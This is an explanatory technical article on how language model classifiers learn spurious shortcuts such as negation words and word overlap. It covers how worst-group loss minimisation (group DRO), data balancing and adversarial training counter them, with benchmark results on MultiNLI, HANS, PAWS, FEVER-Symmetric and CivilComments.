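# Worst-group loss minimisation and adversarial training against spurious shortcuts in language models

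## What is a spurious shortcut, and why does ordinary training learn it?

A spurious shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but is not part of what makes the label correct. It works only on data that resemble the training data. A model that flags toxic comments may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, and a model that compares sentences may learn to treat "never" as proof of a contradiction. A core feature, by contrast, is a property of the input that does determine the label, such as whether the comment insults anyone or whether both sentences can be true at once.

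Worst-group loss minimisation and adversarial training are two families of methods for stopping a model from relying on such cues. The first changes the training objective so that the model has to do well on the kind of example it handles worst. The second trains the model against an adversary that makes its task harder. Most of the controlled evidence on both dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns classifiers built on BERT, a Google language model. Its base version has 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Researchers still study shortcuts in newer models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests for them in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

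### The negation shortcut in numbers

The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. To build the two big collections of such pairs, SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one per label.

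Workers writing hypotheses at speed fall into habits, which leave traces in the data that Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called annotation artefacts. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she is not taking money for them. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as selling the sticks to provide for her family. For entailed ones, they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this. They gave a sample premise about two dogs running through a field and the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

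To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis. Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, such a classifier should do little better than guessing. It got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. They then split the test sets by whether this classifier got each pair right. On MultiNLI, the best of three NLI models that saw both sentences scored 88% on the pairs the classifier got right and 64% on those it got wrong.

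Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the negation artefact into a benchmark that much of the later work uses. They pooled MultiNLI's public training and development sets, reshuffled them and kept half for training, which left unusually large validation and test sets in which even rare kinds of pair are numerous enough to measure. They then marked every pair whose hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A group, in this literature, is a set of examples that share a label and a value of the suspected shortcut. Three labels and two values (negation word or none) make six groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts for the 206,175 training pairs:

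| Label | No negation word in hypothesis | Negation word in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

(The list of words is short. It leaves out "not", so the bamboo sentence would count as having no negation.)

Of the 14,671 pairs with a negation word, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. The rule "negation means contradiction" therefore gives a wrong answer on 3,513 pairs, or 1.7% of the data. A model that followed this rule whenever it met a negation word and made no other mistakes would have an average accuracy of 98.3%, but it would fail on every pair in two of the six groups. The usual way to detect this failure is to measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For this model it would be zero.

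Real models are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on these pairs in the ordinary way and measured an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group tends to be the neutral pairs with a negation word, even though entailed pairs with one are rarer, so rarity alone does not determine which group has the lowest accuracy.

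### Four other test beds

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires labelled groups. The alternative is a separate test set built so that the shortcut fails. Researchers call test data in-distribution if it is drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it is drawn differently. Here, the difference is usually that the shortcut no longer works.

The HANS dataset, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tests for a shortcut based on word overlap. In MultiNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. Among the training pairs with such a hypothesis, 2,158 fit this pattern and 261 break it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, and a model can account for those with a second shortcut. HANS contains 30,000 template-made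 pairs with complete overlap, half of them entailments and half not. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also tests two narrower versions of the pattern, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause or phrase within it. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but on the HANS pairs that break the three patterns it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where random guessing would score 50%. On the pairs that fit the patterns, it scored at least 95%. A model that answers "entailment" nearly every time can therefore score near 50% on HANS overall.

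Paraphrase detection has a similar weakness. The Quora Question Pairs corpus (QQP) has some 400,000 pairs of questions. Only about a thousand pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words automatically to make pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and had people check the results. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% accuracy on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so answering "paraphrase" every time would do almost as well. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), a study of debiasing methods, reports accuracy separately for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, which makes this kind of failure easier to see.

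FEVER-Symmetric is a test set for fact-checking. In the original FEVER dataset, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes" 83% of the time, and that BERT reaches 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. They took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a counterpart for each, with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, evidence that Aristotle studied in Athens supports the claim that he spent time there; invented evidence that he never went supports the claim that he did not visit. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, both with the opposite label. Every claim then appears once with each label, so its wording alone doesn't predict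 the label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones. The test set has two versions, and some papers, such as *Mind the Trade-off*, report results on both.

The examples in CivilComments are real comments from online forums. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released nearly two million of them, 450,000 with labels for the identities they mention, because toxicity classifiers had come to associate the names of often-attacked groups with toxicity. Mentioning an identity is a much weaker cue than negation in MultiNLI. By Idrissi and colleagues' count, 16.4% of training comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 7.9% of the rest. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the usual scoring, which divides the comments about each of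 eight identities into toxic and non-toxic and reports the lowest accuracy among the 16 resulting groups. Although the cue is weak, the shortcut still does damage. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts in data, a smaller relative of BERT scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

### Why the average favours the cue

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. With n examples in total and n_g of them in group g, the average splits up by group:

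average loss = Σ (n_g / n) × (average loss in group g)

The average loss weights each group by its size, so the 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word carry a weight of 0.7%. If they start at the same loss as the 67,376 entailed pairs without one, halving their loss lowers the average about as much as cutting the larger group's loss by 1%. The negation cue is also usually right, since negated pairs are contradictions more than three times as often as they are not. McCoy and colleagues make the general point that if a heuristic often gives the right output, the loss offers little incentive to learn anything harder.

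This does not fully explain why the model fails to learn the core feature as well, which would lower the loss on all the groups. Part of the reason is that the model learns the shortcut faster. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a survey by Du, He and colleagues, describes evidence suggesting that models are biased towards simple features, which they tend to learn early in training. Reading-comprehension models, for example, learned their shortcut within the first few training steps, which affected what they learned later.

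Idrissi and colleagues show the rest of the mechanism in a small simulation. They gave a linear classifier one core feature that separates the two classes almost perfectly, one spurious feature with a correlation of only 0.8 with the label, and 1,200 noise features. They scaled up the spurious feature so that the classifier would learn it faster. Under ERM, the classifier used the spurious feature to classify the majority of examples and memorised the exceptions using the noise. Training error fell to zero without the classifier relying on the core feature, and worst-group accuracy on new data was poor. When they cut the large groups down to the size of the small ones before training, the same classifier relied on the core feature.

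BERT's scores on MultiNLI are consistent with this account. After 20 passes through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' model classified at least 99.9% of the training pairs correctly in every group, but only 65.7% of the test pairs in the worst group. Whatever it learned about the exceptions in training did not carry over well to new ones.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining on a large amount of general text partly protects BERT from relying on spurious shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, the pretrained base version scored 62.5%, and the large version of RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but ten times the pretraining text, scored 77.1%.

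Their explanation is that pretrained models generalise well from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI that resemble the hard half of HANS. To test the idea, they removed non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the most word overlap. Once the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. The gains were also larger where counterexamples were more common. The broadest of the three overlap patterns accounts for 85% of the 727 pairs, and BERT scored 75.8% on it, compared with 52.7% on the pattern in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

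Pretraining brought almost no benefit on PAWS, where the models scored between 36% and 43%. QQP has only 247 pairs of the kind that PAWS tests, but this shortage of counterexamples is probably not the only reason, because PAWS pairs are also harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from each test, every model soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 pairs. Training on several related tasks at once raised BERT's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of that gain disappeared when they deleted 228 counterexamples from QQP, which is strong evidence that the gain depended on those counterexamples.

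Longer training also helped, at least on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Choosing when to stop by in-distribution accuracy may therefore end training too soon. But longer training does not help with every shortcut. On the negation groups, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 66.0% on the worst group after three passes and 65.7% after twenty.

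### The main defences

If a few hundred counterexamples can matter this much, an obvious step is to give them more weight in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this by minimising the highest group loss instead of the average loss, but someone must first have spotted the shortcut and labelled the groups. Adversarial reweighting tries to avoid the need for labels by using a second model or a rule to find examples on which the main model has high loss and increase their weight, on the assumption that the shortcut fails on many of them.

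Other adversaries do not change the weights. An adversarial classifier tries to predict the label, or a protected attribute such as gender, from the main model's internal representation, while the main model is trained to make that prediction fail. In NLI, the adversary might see only the representation of the hypothesis, so it can succeed only by using artefacts. Perturbation training shifts the input or its word embeddings (the model's vectors for words) slightly in whichever direction most raises the loss. Adversarial data are whole new examples that people or programs write, generate or select because current models get them wrong.

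## How does minimising the worst-group loss work?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest. The idea of preparing for the worst of several possible distributions is much older than language models and comes from operations research, where people often must decide before they know how likely the possible outcomes are.

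### From newsvendors to language models

In a survey of the field, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's work of 1958 on the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. With a known probability for every level of demand, the vendor could simply pick the order with the best expected result. Scarf supposed that the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. The vendor then looks for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. In general form, the problem is:

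min over decisions x of max over distributions P in 𝒫 of the expected loss of x under P

The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains the distributions that the decision-maker wants to be ready for. If it contains only the distribution of the training data, the problem is ERM. If it contains every distribution, the worst one puts all its probability on the single most harmful outcome, which usually leads to a very cautious decision. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of set. Scarf's kind of set is often too large, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed a set of adjustable size, containing all distributions within some distance of the observed data.

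Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that, for text, even a set built around the training data can be too broad. They started from a problem with mixed training data. A language model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When they kept the number of review sentences the same but added news until reviews made up only 10% of the data, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. The average loss now mostly measured how well the model predicted news.

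One standard remedy minimises the loss on the worst subset that makes up at least a share α of the training data. Oren and colleagues tried this with individual sentences and α = 0.2, and perplexity went above 80. The worst fifth of a corpus can consist largely of garbled sentences that nobody would want to model. They therefore allowed only whole topics to change in frequency, using a clustering algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics. The uncertainty set contained the mixtures in which no topic's share exceeded its share of the training data divided by α. With α = 0.2, a topic that makes up 10% of the data can receive at most half the weight. The worst mixture gives as much weight as the cap allows to the topic with the highest loss, then to the topic with the next highest, and so on.

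Oren and colleagues also had to change the loss. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so its loss stays higher even when the model predicts it about as well as possible. With the usual loss, training concentrated almost entirely on news. They corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty, from a simple model of word pairs. With both changes, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the 10% mixture. It was also 4 points lower on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the training data contained no news, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by only about 2 points.

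### The objective

Sagawa and colleagues applied the same idea to classifiers with known shortcuts. In place of topics found by clustering, they used labelled groups, such as the six in MultiNLI. Their objective is:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from group g

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss, x for the input and y for its label. In training, the average loss over the group's training examples replaces the expectation.

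The formula has no mixtures in it, although Sagawa and colleagues start from an uncertainty set that contains every mixture of the groups. A mixture gives each group g a weight q_g, where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. If L_g is the expected loss in group g, the loss on the mixture is:

q_1 L_1 + q_2 L_2 + … + q_m L_m

The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.6, a mixture with half its weight on the third group has a loss of 0.75, and the third group alone has a loss of 1.2. The worst mixture is therefore a single group or, if several groups tie for the highest loss, any mixture of those groups. With Oren and colleagues' topics, the worst mixture may include other topics, because the cap can stop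 the worst topic from taking all the weight.

A low worst-group loss keeps the model's expected loss low however the proportions of the groups change. If every group has an expected loss of at most 0.5, so does any test set that mixes the same groups in different proportions. The guarantee does not cover changes within a group, or shortcuts that were not used to define the groups.

The objective also doesn't weight groups by size. The few entailed MultiNLI pairs with a negation word count as much as the many without one, and if the small group's loss is the highest, the objective depends only on that loss until it is no longer the highest. Training requires group labels to compute the group losses, but they are not an input to the model, so the finished model can be used without them.

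Unlike Oren and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues do not subtract a baseline for difficulty. A group with ambiguous or mislabelled examples can therefore keep the highest loss even when the model has little left to learn from it. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a later variant that compares each group's loss with the lowest loss any model could reach on that group. It also proposes minimising the average of the k highest group losses, so that one outlying group cannot dominate training.

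### The algorithm, step by step

One way to minimise the worst-group loss is to repeatedly find the group with the highest loss and take a training step on it. Finding that group exactly requires computing the loss on the whole training set before every step, which is too slow for a large dataset. Oren and colleagues instead used running averages of the topic losses to pick the worst topics afresh at each step. They needed several adjustments to make this stable, including a minimum weight for every topic, and Sagawa and colleagues still saw instability in some settings.

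Sagawa and colleagues' own algorithm never commits to one worst group. It keeps a weight q_g for every group and shifts the weights gradually:

1. Start with a pretrained model and equal weights, 1/m for each of the m groups.
2. Pick a group g at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a step size.
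4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Change the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g. Then go back to step 2.

This method can be seen as a game between two players. In steps 3 and 4, one player moves weight towards groups with high losses. In step 5, the other adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches of examples instead of single ones. Training took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

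The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, which draws an example from every group at each step. Take the three groups from before, each with a weight of 1/3, and let their examples have losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, the multipliers are:

- exp(0.5 × 0.3) = 1.16 for the first two groups
- exp(0.5 × 1.2) = 1.82 for the third

Multiplying each by 1/3 and dividing by the sum gives weights of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.55, and after ten updates the third group would have about 98% of the weight. Normally, the third group's loss falls because the model trains on it more heavily as its weight grows. Once another group has a higher loss, weight starts to shift to that group.

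Only the differences between the losses affect the weights. Adding 1 to all three losses would multiply every weight by the same factor, which step 4 would cancel. In the one-example version, a group gains weight whenever the algorithm draws it, even if its loss is low. But the algorithm draws all groups equally often, and each draw raises a high-loss group's weight by more, so over many steps the high-loss groups gain weight relative to the others.

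### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that this algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss, under certain conditions. Let ε be the gap between the worst-group loss of the model it produces and the lowest worst-group loss that any setting of the parameters can achieve. After T steps, the expected gap is at most:

2m × √(10 (B_θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

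The three constants B are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Because T is under the square root, halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps.

The factor m in front makes the bound loose when there are many groups. Each step samples only one group, and using its loss to estimate the losses of all m groups makes the estimates noisy. By this bound, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of m² log m / ε² examples. Zhang and colleagues showed that drawing one example from every group at each step reduces this to m log m / ε², which is close to the theoretical minimum. They also achieved the same rate with one example per step by replacing the rule for updating the weights with one from the theory of multi-armed bandits (problems in which a player learns only the reward of the option it tried). For MultiNLI, which has six groups, the bound improves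 by a factor of six.

All of these results assume that the loss is convex in the parameters. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but BERT and other neural networks do not. The guarantee also applies to the average of the parameters over all the training steps, whereas people who fine-tune BERT usually keep the parameters from a single step. The case for using the algorithm on language models therefore rests on experiments.

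The gap between theory and practice is still wide. According to *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), most guarantees for distributionally robust optimisation still apply only to convex problems. For non-convex problems, existing methods generally guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss may be far from its minimum. Cao and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm with a stronger guarantee for one non-convex case, a single neuron trained on data that come from several groups and may have arbitrarily wrong labels. The algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best achievable loss, plus a small error, provided that the inputs in every group are well behaved.

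### Why it does nothing once the network fits every example

A more immediate problem appears when a network is large enough to fit its whole training set. If the loss on every training example is close to zero, the average loss and the highest group loss are too. The model is then nearly optimal by both measures, so minimising the highest group loss gives no reason to prefer a different model. The group weights also barely change. If the losses in the example above were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.004, one update would change the ratio between the weights by only 0.15%.

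After 20 passes through MultiNLI, BERT trained with group DRO reached 99.0% training accuracy in the worst group, so the objective had achieved almost everything it could. Worst-group test accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ERM. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for worst-group accuracies in a similar comparison, so the 0.7-point difference is well within the noise. At this stage, the groups differ in how well the model generalises to new examples, which the training loss does not measure.

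This argument shows that the group DRO objective does not favour a better model than ERM finds, but not that group DRO must find the same one. Many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training data perfectly, and some generalise better than others. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in some cases group DRO and ERM do reach the same model.

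The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes only these multiples, so the parameters can only reach points that differ from the starting point by a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those points fits all the examples. Any method that starts from the same place and brings the training loss to zero therefore reaches that point, whether it uses equal weights, fixed unequal weights or the shifting weights of group DRO.

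To illustrate this, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The researchers extended the proof to very wide neural networks with a squared loss. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but they converge to the same direction whatever the weights. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result and adds that deleting examples would change the end point, since the combinations would then draw on fewer inputs. That fits a small simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, in which shrinking the large groups made the classifier rely on the core feature.

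These theorems do not strictly apply to BERT, which is neither linear nor infinitely wide and is fine-tuned for a finite time. Group DRO can beat ERM even when both fit the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues found this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear against water and landbirds against land, so the background is a shortcut. Group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group of test images, and ERM scored 60.0%. Their third dataset was CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the shortcut. Both methods scored 41.1% on its worst group.

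In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger models do worse on the worst group because they can fit the training set more easily. They trained models of many sizes with ERM until the models fitted the data. Larger pretrained versions of BERT had higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Among models without pretraining, size made little difference. Fitting all the training data removes the advantage of group DRO, but it does not mean that a bigger model relies more on the shortcut. Where group labels were available, Pham and colleagues still found group DRO generally better than ERM.

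### How regularisation restores the effect

Regularisation is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. When the model cannot fit everything, some examples keep a high loss, and the objective determines which ones. ERM tends to leave rare groups with a high loss because they add little to the average. Group DRO minimises the worst-group loss, which would rise if a rare group were left this way.

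The simplest measure is to stop training early. Sagawa and colleagues cut BERT's training from 20 passes to 3, the number its developers suggest, and got these accuracies on MultiNLI (in %):

| Method | Passes | Training, average | Training, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 20 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
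| ERM | 3 | 91.5 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 3 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. The gain of nearly 12 points is far too large to be noise from a limited test set. Alone, early stopping added only 0.3 points to ERM's worst-group accuracy, and group DRO added only 0.7 points with long training.

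The training columns help to explain this. After 3 passes, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 83.3% on training pairs and 77.7% on new ones, so most of what it had learned carried over. After 20 passes, it was 99.0% on training pairs and 66.4% on new ones, as one would expect if BERT was memorising the exceptions. The best time to stop depends on the shortcut and the method, however. On HANS, ordinary training did better with more than three passes.

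A second measure penalises large parameters by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the two image datasets, Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, after which neither group DRO nor ERM could fit the training set perfectly. With this stronger penalty, worst-group test accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA under group DRO, but fell to 21.3% and 37.8% under ERM. A strong penalty is therefore not a defence against shortcuts in itself, and it increased the reliance on them when combined with ERM.

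Penalties did not help BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths between 0.01 and 10 on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. They do not explain why BERT and the image models differ. For the language task, the whole benefit of regularisation came from early stopping.

The theory of Zhai and colleagues also requires a strong penalty. They proved that if a wide network trained with a penalty still gets its training loss below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most order √ε. So the penalty has to noticeably worsen training performance before the example weights can make a real difference. In their experiment with six digits, ERM and group DRO still converged to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10.

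Regularisation shrinks the difference between training and test performance, but not equally for every group. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy in the largest group was 1.0 point lower on test images than on training images. In the smallest group, which has only 56 training images, it was 15.4 points lower. Equal training losses would therefore still leave the small group worse off. Sagawa and colleagues' answer is to demand a lower training loss from small groups, by adding an adjustment to the objective:

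min over θ of max over g of { average training loss in group g + C / √n_g }

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant the researcher has to tune. The square root reflects how the error of an estimate commonly shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With C = 1, the adjustment is 0.13 for a group of 56 images and 0.013 for a group of 5,600, so the small group counts as the worst even if its actual loss is up to 0.12 lower. The adjustments matter in group DRO because they can change which group has the highest loss. They would make no difference in ERM, because adding a constant to an average does not change which parameters minimise it.

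On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalised, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points. The constant C has to be chosen with some care, because accuracy was about equal across the Waterbirds groups at C = 2, but at C = 4 the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. Sagawa and colleagues did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI, because stronger penalties had not helped there, so their work left open whether it helps language models.

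Other researchers have tried to make the weights matter even when a model fits all its training data. Zhai and colleagues point to loss functions that push the decision boundary further from examples in small groups. They also mention a loss that falls more slowly than the logistic loss as the model becomes more confident. With this loss, the final direction of a linear classifier depends on the weights. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* combines a related change to the loss with a version of group DRO in which the two players have separate objectives.

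### Why fixed weights may not give the same result

Group DRO works by weighting groups. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and under mild technical conditions, the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. In principle, one could therefore find those weights once and then train in the ordinary way, which may seem simpler. Suppose there are two examples and one parameter θ, with losses θ² and (1 − θ)². The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Minimising the average loss with a weight of one half on each example gives the same θ.

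For non-convex losses this can fail, which Sagawa and colleagues show with another example that has two data points and one parameter. Three settings of the parameter matter:

| Setting | Loss on first point | Loss on second point | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Group DRO selects θ*, where the worst-case loss is 0.6. Minimising a weighted average of the two losses, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, gives a different result. The average is 0.6 at θ* whatever the weights are, w₂ at θ₁, and w₁ at θ₂. Since the weights add up to 1, the smaller one is at most 0.5, so either θ₁ or θ₂ has a lower average than θ*. Every choice of fixed weights therefore leads to a model that fails completely on one of the two points.

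This situation can't arise if the loss is convex. Halfway between θ₁ and θ₂, the loss on each point would be at most 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. The worst-case loss there would also be at most 0.5, so θ* would not be the best choice.

The example shows that suitable weights may not exist, though it is artificial and does not prove that they are missing for BERT on MultiNLI. Group DRO is not guaranteed to find the best solution either, since the convergence proof no longer applies. Even where the right weights exist, they depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. In practice, people usually weight each group by the inverse of its size, which ignores how difficult the group is to learn.

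## Does group DRO do better than balancing the data?

Group DRO adjusts the group weights throughout training. A simpler option is to balance the groups once, before training, and then minimise the average loss as usual. This works about as well on most of the standard benchmarks. The exception is the negation shortcut in MultiNLI, where group DRO beats every form of balancing by several points.

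### Four ways to balance

The two basic techniques are subsampling and reweighting, and each can balance either classes or groups. Subsampling deletes random examples before training until all classes or groups are the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but samples smaller classes or groups more often, so that each makes up an equal share of the training batches on average. Giving rare examples a larger weight in the loss has the same effect on average. Balancing classes requires only the ordinary labels, while balancing groups also requires a label for the shortcut.

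These choices have very different effects on MultiNLI. Its smallest group, the entailed pairs with a negation word, has 1,521 members, so subsampling by group keeps 6 × 1,521 = 9,126 pairs, or 4.4% of the data. Reweighting by group keeps all 206,175 pairs but takes a sixth of the draws from each group. Over the equivalent of one pass, training draws each pair in the smallest group about 23 times and never draws 60% of the largest group. Balancing the classes changes almost nothing, because the three classes are already nearly equal in size and subsampling them deletes only 309 pairs. It makes a big difference on CivilComments, where 11% of the comments are toxic.

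### Why reweighting wears off

Once a model fits all its training data, the weights in reweighting stop mattering, as they do in group DRO, but deleting examples can still change the result. Idrissi and colleagues point out that in unregularised logistic regression, only the examples closest to the decision boundary determine its final position, and subsampling can remove some of them.

Larger networks behaved similarly in their experiments. When they ruled out early stopping and allowed only a weak penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, averaged over four datasets. Group subsampling lost only 1.5 points. (ERM lost 9.4, so part of the damage has nothing to do with weights.)

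Reweighting with early stopping is a lot like subsampling. The best group-reweighted model on MultiNLI stopped training after two passes. By then, training had probably covered about 64% of the largest group and used each pair in the smallest group about 45 times. But subsampling is much faster, with a pass through the data taking a median of 5 minutes with group subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

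### The main comparison

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on MultiNLI, CivilComments and the two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and ran each combination five times. From these they picked the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which means that every method had the benefit of group labels at this stage. These are the average worst-group accuracies on the test data (in %) for six of the methods:

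| Method | Group labels in training | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 67.6 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Class subsampling | No | 64.9 | 51.2 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 68.0 | 67.5 | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 68.9 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 89.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 69.6 | 72.0 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 78.0 | 69.9 | 86.9 | 87.1 |

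On three of the four datasets, the methods that use group labels are too close to rank. Group DRO is 2.1 points behind group reweighting on CivilComments, but the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.9 points, and the difference is not statistically significant. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads by 8.4 points.

On MultiNLI, class subsampling trains on almost the same data as ERM but scored 2.7 points lower, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these numbers. The 2.0-point difference between group reweighting and ERM on MultiNLI therefore means little, but a lead of 8.4 points is hard to attribute to chance.

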